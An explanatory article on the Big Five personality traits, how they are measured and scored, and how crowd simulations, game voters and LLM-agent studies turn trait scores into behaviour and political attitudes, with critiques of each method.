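# The Big Five personality traits in simulated agents, and whether they predict political attitudes

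## The five traits, their measurement, and their use as a prior

The Big Five describes personality with five scores: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Psychologists also call it OCEAN, after the initials. It gradually became the standard vocabulary of personality psychology. In *Paradigm Shift to the Integrative Big-Five Trait Taxonomy*, John, Naumann and Soto (2008) counted more than 300 publications a year on it by 2006, compared with fewer than 50 for the two older models it had overtaken.

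Researchers who simulate people have used the five scores because a few numbers give each simulated person something like a character. Some of these simulations concern politics, and their modellers may also expect the scores to correlate with ideology, as they do in real people.

### What the traits describe

Each trait is a continuous scale between two extremes. The items below come from the BFI-2, a 60-item questionnaire presented in Soto and John's *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)* and developed from an earlier inventory. Each item completes the sentence "I am someone who...", and respondents rate their agreement from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). The last column lists facets, which are narrower traits within one of the five.

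| Trait | High end | Low end | Sample items | BFI-2 facets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | Curious, imaginative, drawn to art and ideas | Conventional, concrete, few intellectual or artistic interests | "Is curious about many different things"; "Has few artistic interests" (low end) | Curiosity, aesthetic sensitivity, imagination |
| Conscientiousness | Orderly, persistent, plans ahead | Careless, disorganised, impulsive | "Keeps things neat and tidy"; "Tends to be lazy" (low end) | Organisation, productiveness, responsibility |
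| Extraversion | Sociable, assertive, energetic | Quiet, reserved | "Is full of energy"; "Tends to be quiet" (low end) | Sociability, assertiveness, energy level |
| Agreeableness | Kind, trusting, considerate | Antagonistic, critical, suspicious | "Assumes the best about people"; "Starts arguments with others" (low end) | Compassion, respectfulness, trust |
| Neuroticism | Anxious, sad, moody | Calm, even-tempered | "Worries a lot"; "Is relaxed, handles stress well" (low end) | Anxiety, depression, emotional volatility |

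The trait names describe the traits poorly. Agreeableness does not mean a tendency to agree with people; John and colleagues place submissiveness closer to the introverted end of extraversion. Non-psychologists often take "openness to experience" to mean openness to other people, and "neurotic" still sounds like a diagnosis, so Soto and John renamed the two traits Open-Mindedness and Negative Emotionality. The old names are still used nearly everywhere, including in simulations, where a language model may well interpret a trait word in its everyday sense if the prompt doesn't define it.

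### Where the model came from

The Big Five grew out of the lexical hypothesis, the idea that people coin words for the differences between persons that matter most to them, so a language's trait words are a rough map of personality. *The Structure of Phenotypic Personality Traits*, a 1993 review by the psychologist Lewis Goldberg, traces the idea to Francis Galton, who used a dictionary in 1884 to estimate how many English words describe character. Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert made a full count in 1936 and found almost 18,000.

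Researchers reduce such a list with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few dimensions behind many ratings. If people who call themselves talkative also tend to call themselves energetic and assertive, but are about as likely as anyone else to call themselves tidy, then the first three words belong to one factor and "tidy" belongs to another. In the 1940s Raymond Cattell cut the list to 35 variables, largely because the computations were so expensive, and thought he had found a dozen factors, but others could not reproduce them. In 1961 Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal reanalysed data from eight samples and reported "five relatively strong and recurrent factors and nothing more of any consequence".

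Goldberg named the traits the "Big Five" in 1981, using "big" to mean that each is very broad. In 1990 he had people rate themselves on 1,710 adjectives, a list made without Cattell's shortcuts, and found the same five factors. They stayed almost unchanged when he extracted more than five. Paul Costa and Robert McCrae worked with questionnaires and had built one around neuroticism, extraversion and openness (hence "NEO"). In 1983 they noticed that these matched three of the lexical factors, and they then added scales for agreeableness and conscientiousness. To find what the competing versions had in common, Oliver John had ten judges study the published findings and sort 300 adjectives among the five traits. The 112 words on which at least 90% of the judges agreed became the basis of the Big Five Inventory (BFI) in 1991.

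### From answers to a score

The BFI-2 measures sociability, a facet of extraversion, with four items. Suppose someone answers 4 to "Is outgoing, sociable", 4 to "Is talkative", 2 to "Tends to be quiet" and 3 to "Is sometimes shy, introverted". The last two items describe low sociability, so the researcher reverses them by subtracting each answer from 6, which turns 2 into 4 and leaves 3 as it is. The sociability score is the average of 4, 4, 4 and 3, which is 3.75. A trait score is the average of twelve items, calculated in the same way.

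Reversed items correct for yea-saying, the habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content. Half of the items on every BFI-2 scale are reversed, so a person who answers 5 throughout scores exactly 3, the midpoint. The original BFI had eight ordinary openness items and only two reversed ones, so the same person would have scored 4.2 on openness and appeared very open-minded. Soto and John note that this habit varies more among children and among adults with little schooling.

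Whether a score of 3.75 is high depends on how other people score. Distance from the average is usually measured in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how far scores typically lie from their average. In an imaginary town, adults average 3.2 on extraversion with an SD of 0.8. A resident who scores 4.0 is one SD above the average, higher than about 84% of the town if scores follow a bell curve. In a town that averaged 4.0, the same resident would be average.

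The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP) is a free collection of questionnaire items. Its guide *Interpreting Individual IPIP Scale Scores* suggests that researchers treat scores within half a standard deviation of the sample's average as "average". If the scores follow a bell curve, this puts 38% of people in the middle and 31% on each side. The guide also warns against sorting people into types such as "introvert". The IPIP's *Information about Norms and Data Sets* calls most ready-made norms misleading and recommends using averages from one's own sample.

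Respondents already compare themselves with others when they answer the questionnaire. The International Personality Item Pool's *New IPIP 50 item scale* instructs them to describe themselves relative to people they know of their own sex and roughly their own age. If they follow this closely, their answers already leave out part of any difference between men and women, or between young and old. So an agent with "openness 4.2" has no definite personality until the modeller specifies which group's average and standard deviation the figure refers to.

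### Differences between groups and links between measures

Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages, measured in SDs within the groups:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) / SD within the groups

If the imaginary town's amateur actors average 3.6 on extraversion and its gardeners 3.2, with an SD of 0.8 in each group, then d is 0.5. Although the averages clearly differ, a randomly chosen actor is more extraverted than a randomly chosen gardener only about 64% of the time.

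A correlation (r) is the strength of a straight-line link between two measures, from −1 to 1. To compute it, one expresses each measure in SDs above or below its average, multiplies each person's two figures, and averages the products. Suppose extraversion in the town correlates at .30 with evenings out per month, and residents average 6 evenings with an SD of 4. For a resident one SD above average in extraversion, the best guess is 0.30 × 4 = 1.2 extra evenings, for a total of 7.2. The square of r, here .09, is the share of variance that the two measures have in common. The other 91% of the variance in evenings out remains even among residents with exactly the same extraversion, whose evenings out vary with an SD of about 3.8, only slightly less than the SD of 4 for the whole town.

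A correlation of .30 is useful for predicting the behaviour of large groups but is very little help in predicting what one person will do. A simulation in which every extravert goes out more than every introvert gets the direction of the relationship right but greatly overstates its strength.

### Reliability, and what "openness" contains

Reliability is the consistency of a measurement. One form of it is agreement between two sittings. When 110 students took the BFI-2 again after eight weeks, their two sets of trait scores correlated at .76 to .84. Another form is agreement among the items of one scale, which researchers summarise as Cronbach's alpha. For k items whose average correlation with one another is r, the standardised version is

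alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The table gives alphas for the main questionnaires. The BFI and NEO alphas come from Soto and John's student sample, and the IPIP alphas come from the International Personality Item Pool's *Characteristics of the Preliminary IPIP Scales Measuring the Big-Five Domains*.

| Questionnaire | Items | Facets | Alpha, lowest to highest trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEO PI-R | 240 | 30 | .89 to .93 |
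| NEO-FFI (short form of the NEO PI-R) | 60 | none | .73 to .87 |
| BFI | 44 | none in the original design | .80 to .88 |
| BFI-2 | 60 | 15 | .85 to .90 |
| IPIP 50-item scales | 50 | none | .79 to .87 |

The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP) is practical for researchers who simulate people because its more than 3,000 items are in the public domain, free to copy, translate or edit. Goldberg launched it in 1998 and ran it until his death in March 2026.

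Some very short forms have only two items per trait. In the *Ten-Item Personality Inventory* (TIPI), by Samuel Gosling and colleagues, each item is a pair of adjectives such as "Anxious, easily upset". *The 10-Item Big Five Inventory* is meant for studies under extreme time pressure. Scales this short are less reliable. Items in the 50-item IPIP scales correlate at .34 on average, so by the formula for alpha, ten of them give .84 and two would give .51. Low reliability also weakens every correlation, multiplying it by the square root of the scale's reliability. A true correlation of .30 with a perfectly measured outcome would show up as about .27 with ten items and about .21 with two.

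John and colleagues advise against ten-item forms except in unusual circumstances, such as a national telephone survey. Colby College's *The Big Five Inventory–2 (BFI-2)* recommends the full 60 items over its 30- and 15-item versions for most studies. But political surveys have little room for 60 personality items, and a modeller who takes a correlation from a ten-item survey is using one diluted by the short form.

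A scale can be consistent without being valid, that is, without measuring the right thing. One way to check validity is to compare people's self-ratings with ratings by someone who knows them. On the BFI-2, self-ratings correlated with a friend's or partner's ratings at .56 on average, which is decent but far from perfect agreement. Another way is to compare questionnaires, which differ in what they include under openness. The NEO version has a "values" facet, in which agreeing with an item on looking to religious authorities for decisions on moral issues counts as low openness. John's team tried items on conventionality for the BFI but dropped them because they did not correlate well with the rest of the scale, while the TIPI includes the item "Conventional, uncreative".

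The discrepancy goes back to the word lists. American researchers had kept words like "liberal" and "progressive" among their trait terms, while the German team classified attitudes separately. This difference matters little for most purposes, but it matters a good deal for politics, because a scale that includes a question about religious authority will correlate with social conservatism (attitudes about tradition and order) partly because their content overlaps. I think a reported link between "openness" and politics is therefore incomplete without the name of the questionnaire.

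### What five scores leave out

Critics have long complained that the Big Five is not a theory of personality, and John and colleagues agree. The model describes regularities in behaviour but does not explain them, and it does not cover how a person came to be that way or how traits combine within one individual. The five traits are also coarse. John and colleagues compare them to the categories "plant" and "animal", which are useful for a first sorting but weak for predicting what a particular creature will do. Facets recover some of the detail, though researchers disagree about how many there are. The BFI-2 has 15, the NEO PI-R has 30, and another scheme has 45.

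The Big Five's main rival is HEXACO, which has a sixth trait, honesty-humility, covering sincerity, fairness and reluctance to exploit others. The other five traits don't all match the Big Five. The SAPA Project, a personality research site, reports that only extraversion, conscientiousness and openness are close matches. Agreeableness differs substantially between the models, and so does HEXACO's emotionality from neuroticism. In 2008, John and colleagues were sceptical of additional factors, arguing that they rarely recurred across independent teams. HEXACO's proponents reply that six factors recur across many languages. Simulating people doesn't require settling this dispute, but a model of cheating or corruption that uses only the Big Five lacks the trait that most directly describes such behaviour.

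### Simulated people and the trait prior

An agent-based model is a computer simulation in which many agents follow rules and interact. It represents a trait as a number in an equation. The modeller specifies, for instance, how likely an agent is to adopt a neighbour's opinion, runs thousands of agents together, and observes how the group behaves.

An LLM agent is a simulated person whose words or choices come from a large language model. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) explains that these models generate text one word or word-fragment at a time, each conditional on the text so far. A persona prompt, which tells the model which person to play, can therefore shape what it writes next. An example is "You are a 45-year-old nurse, very agreeable and rather anxious." In *TerraLingua* (2026), a recent study from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at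 Austin, LLM agents gather energy, talk, reproduce and die on a grid. They have stable personality traits so that they differ from one another in lasting ways, beyond their tasks and circumstances.

The reliability evidence above comes from human respondents and may not hold for such agents. Ye and colleagues consider it a basic open problem whether "personality" means the same thing in a language model as in a person.

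In Bayesian statistics a prior is what one assumes before seeing the data. A trait prior is, by analogy, the set of assumptions in a simulation about agents' traits, and about what those traits imply, before the modeller has data on any individual. It breaks into three assumptions:

- Distribution: how traits are spread in a population or group. This covers averages and SDs, and also how the traits go together. Extraversion and neuroticism correlate at about −.35 on the BFI-2, so drawing the five scores independently produces too many anxious extraverts.
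- Behaviour: what an agent with given scores does in a given situation, and how much agents with the same scores still differ.
- Attitudes: which political views an agent with given scores holds, on which issues, and how tightly the views follow from the scores.

Any one of these can fail while the others hold. The agreeable nurse's score might be too high because the modeller gave all nurses the same highly agreeable profile. Or the score might be fair, but she gives way in every argument, where a real person with that score would give way only somewhat more often than most. Or she might argue realistically but hold views on welfare spending that agreeableness does not predict in real nurses.

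An equation-based model states its assumptions explicitly, so a critic can find a coefficient and object to it. With an LLM agent, the modeller may specify only the trait scores. The links from those scores to behaviour and politics then come from what the language model learned in training, and nobody has stated how strong they are.

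## How simulations turn trait scores into behaviour

For a trait score such as "extraversion 0.9" to affect a simulation, modellers must convert it into behaviour, such as a walking speed, a vote or a line of dialogue. They have done this with formulas, prompts and extra training of a language model.

Whichever of these methods they use, modellers have to decide how much a small change in a score affects behaviour, whether a trait matters more in some situations than others, and whether its effect depends on the agent's other traits. They often decide at least one of these without meaning to.

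### Formulas for crowds

Computer animators want crowds whose members differ, but setting dozens of parameters for every figure is tedious. Durupınar, Pelechano and colleagues (2011), in *How the Ocean Personality Model Affects the Perception of Crowds*, added personality rules to an existing crowd simulator called HiDAC. The user divides the crowd into groups and gives each group an average and a standard deviation for every trait. The program draws each agent's five scores from those bell curves, on a scale from 0 to 1, and calculates the agent's behaviour from them. Some of the rules are:

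| Behaviour | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Walking speed | Extraversion + 1 | From 1 to 2, rising smoothly |
| Number of actions while exploring | 10 × openness | From 0 to 10, rising smoothly |
| Personal space in front | Lower, middle or upper third of extraversion | 0.8, 0.7 or 0.5 metres |
| Waiting for another agent to go first | Lower, middle or upper third of agreeableness | 1, 5 or 50 units of time |
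| Pushing | Weight × extraversion + weight × (1 − agreeableness) | Pushes if the sum is at least 0.5 |

The rules that turn trait scores into behaviour are based on the adjectives psychologists use to describe each trait. Psychologists describe extraverts as energetic, so extraverted agents walk faster. They describe disagreeable people as rude and harsh, so disagreeable agents push. A trait gets a larger weight for a behaviour when more adjectives connect the two, and the weights for each behaviour add up to 1. The calculation doesn't use measurements of how fast real extraverts walk.

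Under some of these rules, a small difference in trait scores can produce a large difference in behaviour. Suppose the two weights for pushing are both 0.5. An agent who scores 0.60 on both extraversion and agreeableness gets 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.50, and pushes. An agent with the same extraversion but an agreeableness of 0.62 gets 0.49, and doesn't. Durupınar and colleagues call the sum a probability, but their rule compares it with a fixed threshold, so the first agent always pushes and the second never does. Waiting time also jumps from 5 to 50 as agreeableness passes two thirds.

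Simple rules can still produce collective effects, such as congestion, that are not written into any of the formulas. In one scene, two groups walk through each other. The groups got past when the agents averaged 0.9 on agreeableness and conscientiousness, but when the average was 0.1 they jammed in the middle, because the agents pushed, refused to wait and did not keep to the right.

To test the system, Durupınar and colleagues showed 15 videos to 70 people and asked how well adjectives such as "kind" or "calm" described the figures. For 13 of the 19 adjectives, the average ratings had a statistically significant correlation with the trait settings. "Changeable" was an exception, because viewers thought the unconscientious agents were rude, but very consistently so. The test suits animation, where the audience has to recognise the character, but it is weak evidence about people, since viewers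 and designers may share the same assumptions about what extraverts do. *Simulating Crowds with OCEAN Personality Traits* compares these rules with a mapping that uses video of real crowds, and so at least starts from observed movement.

In the 2011 system the user can edit the traits during an animation, but nothing that happens to an agent changes them. Durupınar, Güdükbay and colleagues argue in *Psychological Parameters for Crowd Simulation* that fixed traits alone cannot represent an impulsive member of a mob, so they put emotions between traits and behaviour. Agents' evaluations of events and one another produce emotions, which fade over time. Emotions also spread, and an agent can catch anger once the anger around it passes a threshold. Personality influences how strongly agents express emotions and how much they empathise with others. An agent in a protest scene with demonstrators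 and police can therefore act differently as the scene develops, even though its traits never change.

### Voters built from facets

Non-player characters (NPCs), the background figures in video games, often repeat the same few lines. Georgeson (2016), in *NPCs Vote!*, wanted to make them more human and tested a personality engine, Extreme AI, by simulating an election. The engine follows the NEO model and stores 30 facet scores for each character, from 0 to 100. Georgeson created 100 voters and set their politics using four of the six openness facets: fantasy, aesthetics, ideas and values.

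| Voters | Number | Score on each of the four facets |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 10 | 10 |
| Conservative | 10 | 20 |
| Leaning conservative | 5 | 30 |
| Neutral | 25 | 50 |
| Unwilling to vote | 25 | 50 |
| Leaning liberal | 5 | 60 |
| Liberal | 10 | 70 |
| Very liberal | 10 | 80 |

Strong partisans on both sides also score 80 on dutifulness and trust. The unwilling voters score 10 on assertiveness and positive emotions, the two facets that determine the desire to vote.

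The electorate contains no imaginative conservatives or conventional liberals. Very conservative voters are 40 points from the neutral score but very liberal voters are only 30, and voters who lean conservative are twice as far from neutral as those who lean liberal. Georgeson chose the facets from published tables that link adjectives to traits, much as the crowd designers had done. One of the four, the values facet, is already partly about politics, and the engine's description of it equates a low score with conservatism.

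The campaign changes each voter's attitudes in small steps. When Jackson, the conservative candidate, promises free public transport, lower taxes and a better transport system all at once, the program raises conservatives' liking for him by two steps and their distrust by one. It raises liberals' liking by one step and their distrust by two. The engine adds some variation, so voters with identical scores can react differently. A poll then records whom they would choose.

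Georgeson wrote these partisan reactions by hand for each group of voters rather than deriving them from personality, and describes the set-up as "necessarily arbitrary". As an alternative, Georgeson suggests applying the same adjustment to everyone and letting the voters' own facets produce the differences.

Over 16 runs, about 25 voters leaned towards each party, the same split as in the set-up. The campaign had one effect that Georgeson had not planned. When the liberal candidate declared his love for the rabbits overrunning the countryside, more voters came to like rabbits.

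### Emotion equations with a language model attached

Marigliano, Carragher and Carley (2026), in *Modeling Event-Conditioned Emotional Expression Response with LLM Agents*, combine formulas with a language model. Their system, from Carnegie Mellon University, has 537 simulated Americans and Canadians who post on social media about the news. Each persona has five trait scores between 0 and 1. The program converts these into eight emotions (joy, trust, fear, surprise, sadness, disgust, anger and anticipation):

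baseline emotions = W × traits

W is a grid of weights, with a row for each emotion and a column for each trait. To calculate fear, for example, the program multiplies each trait score by its weight in the fear row and adds the results. Neuroticism has a weight of 0.6 for negative emotions. The main positive, sociable and novelty-seeking links, such as extraversion to joy, have weights of 0.4, and more indirect effects have weights of 0.3. Neuroticism reduces joy, with a weight of −0.3.

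The program then adjusts the emotions for the event. Salience (u) is the importance of the topic, from 0 to 1, and stance (s) runs from −1 (complete opposition) to 1 (complete support).

joy, trust, anticipation = baseline + 0.25 × u × s

anger, disgust, sadness, fear = baseline − 0.25 × u × s

surprise = baseline − 0.25 × (2u − 1)

Any result below 0 becomes 0, and any result above 1 becomes 1.

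One of the personas, a far-left American called Ethan Roberts, reacts to the 2022 Supreme Court decision that overturned Roe v. Wade and ended the constitutional right to abortion. The event has a salience of 0.81 for him, and his stance is −0.965. Suppose that his neuroticism is 0.8 and that no other trait affects his fear. (Marigliano and colleagues do not print the full grid, so other traits may contribute.) His baseline fear is then 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The event adds 0.25 × 0.81 × 0.965, or about 0.20, which raises his fear to about 0.68.

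A much calmer persona with the same politics and a neuroticism of 0.2 starts with a fear score of 0.12, which rises to about 0.32. The event adds the same amount to both personas' fear, so the gap between them stays at 0.36. The equations therefore prevent anxious personas from reacting more strongly to bad news than calm ones, except where a score reaches 0 or 1. Marigliano and colleagues acknowledge that the real relationship between personality and emotion may not be linear.

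The weights are also partly guesswork. Marigliano and colleagues took the direction of each link from psychological research, but they describe the numbers as "bounded calibration coefficients, not direct empirical estimates". A weight of 0.6 means that they considered the link strong, not that anyone measured 0.6 in people.

Political stance has a separate source:

stance = weight × community's stance + weight × country's stance + random variation

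The persona's general political leaning also comes from its community, such as a student union or a chamber of commerce. A lookup table converts that leaning into moral values such as care, fairness and respect for authority. None of these steps uses the five traits, so an open-minded persona is no more likely to be left-wing than a closed-minded one in the same community. It is unusual for modellers to keep personality and politics separate in this way.

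The most detailed prompt gives GPT-4o-mini the persona's traits, moral values, political leaning, adjusted emotions and stance, along with news excerpts and posts from neighbours in the network. The model then writes a post, and the cycle repeats for ten rounds. The model may connect traits with politics on its own, and it doesn't simply copy the calculated emotions. The equations raise the anger of anyone who opposes the abortion ruling, and the sample leans left, yet average anger in the posts was 0.100 with the full prompt, compared with 0.227 when the prompt left out all psychological information.

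### Prompts made of adjectives

Many modellers describe the personality in words instead of using equations. They give this short description to a language model, which replaces the rule, and treat what the model writes or chooses next as the agent's behaviour.

Newsham and Prince (2025), in *Personality-Driven Decision-Making in LLM-Based Autonomous Agents*, use about the simplest method. Their agents imitate office workers on a decoy computer system to keep hackers occupied. The prompt names a single trait, as in "Imagine you are an extraverted person, characterised by being outgoing, energetic, public", followed by the time of day, the tasks still to do and the tasks already done. The agent returns the code of the task it will do next. This prompt can be compared cleanly with one that mentions no personality, but it leaves the other four traits unspecified, so the language model can fill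 them in with whatever it associates with extraverts.

Gregory Serapio-García and colleagues developed a fuller method, which matches each end of each trait with a list of adjectives and can vary their strength, so that a prompt can describe someone as a bit anxious or extremely anxious. *LLM-Driven Personalities for Decision Making in Emergency Simulations* (Calzolari, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) uses the same adjectives but reduces the grading to three values: −1 for low, 0 for neutral and 1 for high.

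Calzolari and colleagues simulated agents in an office while a fire spreads. Each agent receives up to five increasingly serious alerts and can evacuate, carry on working or panic. Agents on their way out may also meet someone who has panicked and have to decide whether to help. The researchers tested one profile for each trait, with that trait set to 1 and the other four to −1, plus a neutral profile.

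This design makes the names of the profiles misleading. The prompt describes the "conscientious" agent as orderly, responsible and hardworking, but also as unfriendly, immoral, dishonest, selfish, unimaginative and unintelligent. When the "conscientious" and "open" agents met a panicked colleague, they always refused to help. Calzolari and colleagues attribute this to the adjectives for low agreeableness. They are surely right, so the refusals are not evidence about the effects of conscientiousness or openness. The neutral profile is flawed in a different way, because its prompt contains the adjectives for both ends of every trait. It describes the agent as both kind and unkind, and both calm and anxious, whereas a person with average scores is not very close to either end.

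The adjectives used for extraverted agents, such as "bold" and "adventurous", are also very strong. They are reasonable words for an extravert at a party, but the language model seems to have taken them to extremes in a fire. Only about 20% of the "extraverted" agents evacuated, and one explained that it could see "thick smoke and flames everywhere, but I'm comfortable at my desk".

The adjective list for high openness includes "socially progressive", and the list for low openness includes "socially conservative". A modeller who uses the complete lists in a political simulation has therefore told open agents their politics in advance. If those agents then give progressive answers, the model has followed an instruction, which is no evidence that it has learned a link between openness and ideology.

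### High or low on all five traits

Five traits with two levels each make 32 profiles. Tian, Mohler and colleagues (2026), in *Learning dynamics from online-offline systems of LLM agents*, assign these at random to 128 agents, four per profile, and connect each agent to five others. One agent receives news of a protest or an attack in the Philippines. If it shares the story, its neighbours decide whether to pass it on, and the process continues for 15 rounds. An agent with several neighbours who have shared the story is asked several times, so the outcome depends on exposure as well as personality.

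Because the traits are assigned at random, they do not correlate as they do in people, among whom neurotic extraverts are relatively rare. This makes the effects of each trait easier to separate, but the simulated population is not realistic.

Tian and colleagues summarise the agents' decisions with a logistic model, which adds up coefficients and converts the sum into a probability:

probability of sharing = 1 / (1 + e^(−sum))

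In the simpler version, the sum starts at −3.07. High openness adds 7.63, high extraversion 2.50 and high agreeableness 1.63. High neuroticism subtracts 0.97, high conscientiousness 0.19 and a violent event 1.22. For a peaceful protest, an agent who is low on all five traits has a 4% probability of sharing. That rises to 99% if only openness is high, and to 47% if the other four traits are high and openness is low.

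Changing one word in the prompt thus turns an agent that almost never shares such news into one that almost always does. This may be partly because the prompt also describes the behaviour expected of each trait. A binary prompt can't express the small difference between two people who are slightly above and slightly below average in openness, because it puts them in opposite categories.

The simpler model also assumes that each trait adds the same amount regardless of the other traits. The main version in the paper instead estimates a separate coefficient for each of the 32 profiles, so extraversion can matter a great deal in open agents and hardly at all in closed ones. But it still adds the same coefficient for violent events to every profile. As in the Carnegie Mellon equations, personality and situation do not interact in the formula, although they may well have interacted in the language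 model's decisions.

### Complete questionnaire answers

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Designing AI-Agents with Personalities*, object that high/low prompts treat continuous traits as switches. Their alternative is to give the agent a person's answers to all 60 items of the BFI-2. They took these from 438 people who had completed the questionnaire and made one agent to match each person, in four versions:

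| Prompt | Example |
|---|---|
| Simple high/low | "You are high in Extraversion." |
| High/low with adjectives | The same, followed by "You are outgoing, sociable, assertive, and energetic." |
| Items with numbers | "Is outgoing, sociable: 5", with an explanation of the scale |
| BFI-2-Expanded | "I am very outgoing, sociable." |

The BFI-2-Expanded format replaces the five degrees of agreement with five complete sentences for each item. The resulting prompt describes the agent in about 60 sentences and can include combinations of answers that a trait score hides. Huang and colleagues give an example agent that is "very talkative" but also "often shy, introverted", and fascinated by art but "not at all original". Someone with the opposite answers on those two openness items might have the same openness score.

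Each agent then rated itself on a different test, the 40-adjective Mini-Markers. The newer language models' scores clustered at the extremes with the high/low prompts but spread out much as the human scores did when the prompts contained complete questionnaire answers. The older GPT-3.5 gave more moderate answers whatever the prompt. Tian and colleagues used a version of GPT-3.5 for their news-sharing agents, so agents using newer models might divide even more sharply under the same high/low profiles.

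The comparison is a little unfair to the high/low prompts because Huang and colleagues counted anyone who averaged above 2.5 as high, although the midpoint of the 1-to-5 scale is 3. A rather disorganised person who scored 2.6 for conscientiousness and a person who scored 4.9 therefore both became agents described as "high in Conscientiousness". A better cut-off would have corrected some of the excess of high scorers, but the differences within each half would still have been lost.

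Even the detailed prompts may make agents' answers too consistent. BFI-2 and Mini-Markers scores correlated at .80 on average in the human participants, and at .90 in GPT-4o agents given the BFI-2-Expanded prompt. This is a mild case of over-determination, in which a persona predicts simulated answers more closely than the same facts about a person predict real answers. Real answers are less predictable because people have moods, read questions carelessly, and know things about themselves that the prompt's 60 sentences leave out.

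The format also requires more data than most modellers have. Five trait scores do not determine 60 answers, so a modeller without individual questionnaires has to generate the answers from published averages and correlations. Huang and colleagues demonstrate one way to do this.

### Training on text by people with known traits

All of these prompts rely on what the language model already associates with personality words. In *BIG5-CHAT*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that such prompts tend to produce surface-level traits. They also find it odd to tell a text-based model that it is the life of the party. Another complaint is that researchers often write the prompts from the questionnaires they later use to test the agent, so a good score may show only that the model can repeat its instructions. Huang and colleagues reduce this problem by testing with a different questionnaire, but both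 questionnaires consist of descriptions of personality.

Li and colleagues start instead from 846,304 Facebook posts, each with its author's scores on the five traits. They proceed in three steps.

One method starts by converting every trait score into "high" or "low" and training five copies of the language model Llama 3 8B, one for each trait. These "expert generators" learn to write posts like those of high or low scorers.

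They then use the experts to produce conversations. A language model gives every possible next word a numerical score and picks among the words accordingly. Li and colleagues add the expert's scores to those of an ordinary model:

combined score = ordinary score + γ × expert score

The number γ (gamma) sets how strongly the expert influences the model. Suppose the ordinary model gives "fun" and "plan" a score of 2 each, while the high-openness expert gives them 1 and −1. With γ at 0.5, the combined scores are 2.5 and 1.5. If these were the only two words available, the probability of "fun" would rise from 50% to 73%, or to 98% with γ at 2.

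The BIG5-CHAT dataset has 100,000 exchanges, built from 10,000 everyday scenes in an existing collection of dialogues. Each scene has ten replies to the same remark, with a high and a low version for each trait. In an example about snacks, the speaker with high openness suggests getting some to "make it even more fun", while the speaker with low openness asks to "stick to the plan".

In the last step, Li and colleagues train a language model on these exchanges. They try supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the replies, and direct preference optimisation, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse replies. Both outperform prompting on personality questionnaires.

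To check whether the experts had captured the traits, Li and colleagues trained a separate program to recognise high and low scorers from their posts. It identified the intended level in 80% of the experts' posts, compared with 59% of posts that GPT-4o-mini wrote from a prompt. Guessing would give about 50%, so the prompted posts showed very little of the personality that the program had learned to detect in real ones. This supports the claim that models prompted with a personality write differently from people who have those traits. However, the experts had an advantage in the test because they learned from the same collection of posts as the program.

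The human evidence is also several steps away from the final model. People wrote the Facebook posts, but GPT-3.5 wrote the original dialogues, and the experts and the ordinary model together wrote the replies. Li and colleagues also reduced the continuous trait scores to high or low before training, with no level in between. Each reply expresses only one trait, so the data do not show how someone who is both highly open and disagreeable would sound. Other researchers directly change a model's internal activity along a direction associated with a trait, but Huang and colleagues note that this approach still lacks fine control over how the trait is expressed.

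### Intensity, situation and combinations of traits

| Method | Levels of a trait | Role of the situation | How traits combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd formulas (Durupınar and colleagues) | Continuous scores, but some rules have sudden jumps | A separate rule for each behaviour | Weighted sums |
| *NPCs Vote!* (Georgeson) | Seven levels of the openness facets | Hand-written reactions for each group of voters | Four facets always move together |
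| Emotion equations (Marigliano and colleagues) | Continuous | An event shifts everyone with the same stance and salience equally | Weighted sums, then the language model |
| Single-trait prompt (Newsham and Prince) | Two | Time and task list in the prompt | Other traits unspecified |
| Adjective lists (Calzolari and colleagues) | Three | Description and alerts in the prompt | Left to the language model |
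| High/low profiles (Tian and colleagues) | Two | News text in the prompt | Left to the language model, across 32 profiles |
| BFI-2-Expanded (Huang and colleagues) | Five for each of 60 items | Task in the prompt | Left to the language model, including mixed answers within a trait |
| BIG5-CHAT (Li and colleagues) | Two | Everyday conversations in the training data | One trait at a time |

Language models adapt to new situations more easily than crowd formulas do. If a designer adds a flood or an election, somebody has to write a new rule for the formula, but a prompt works in any situation that the modeller can describe. The drawback is that the modeller does not know in advance which adjective in the prompt will dominate, as the example of the extraverts who stayed in the burning building shows.

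The methods also differ in how much variety they leave among agents with the same scores. In the crowd formulas, two agents with equal extraversion have exactly the same maximum speed. This is easy to repair. If extraversion and walking speed correlated at .30 in real people, a modeller could measure both in standard deviations and write:

speed = 0.30 × extraversion + 0.95 × individual difference

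The program would draw each agent's individual difference at random once and keep it for the whole run. Agents would then differ in lasting ways that extraversion does not explain, and the correlation would be about the right strength.

A prompt has no such parameter, though language models do have a setting called temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice of words. Calzolari and colleagues set it very low, at 0.1, and all 100 of their "conscientious" agents evacuated. A higher temperature would have produced more varied decisions, but the variation would be random in every answer, whereas real people with the same trait scores differ from one another in stable ways. To get stable differences from a prompt, the modeller has to give the agents different histories, jobs and circumstances, and the language model will also infer behaviour from those details in ways the modeller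 hasn't specified.

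## How simulated populations are given their trait scores

Every agent needs trait scores before any of these methods can produce behaviour. Modellers take the scores from independent random draws, published averages, a language model, or real people's questionnaire answers. The source determines which kinds of people the simulation contains, and in what proportions.

### Four sources of scores

The easiest method is to draw each of an agent's five scores independently at random, as Durupınar and colleagues did for their crowds. *Persona Generators* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, refines this method with quasi-random draws, which spread agents evenly along each trait, without the clumps and gaps that random draws can leave. A language model then turns each agent's scores into a written description.

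Modellers can use published averages to base the draws on a real group. *Open-Source Personality Trait Norms for the United Kingdom and Ireland* (Twomey and Johnson, 2022) provides tables based on 18,591 people, with separate figures for ages 14–17, 18–25, and 30 and over. A modeller can use them to give teenagers and adults different averages, but the single table for everyone 30 and over doesn't show any change between 30 and 80. Some modellers may prefer national averages, which also have problems.

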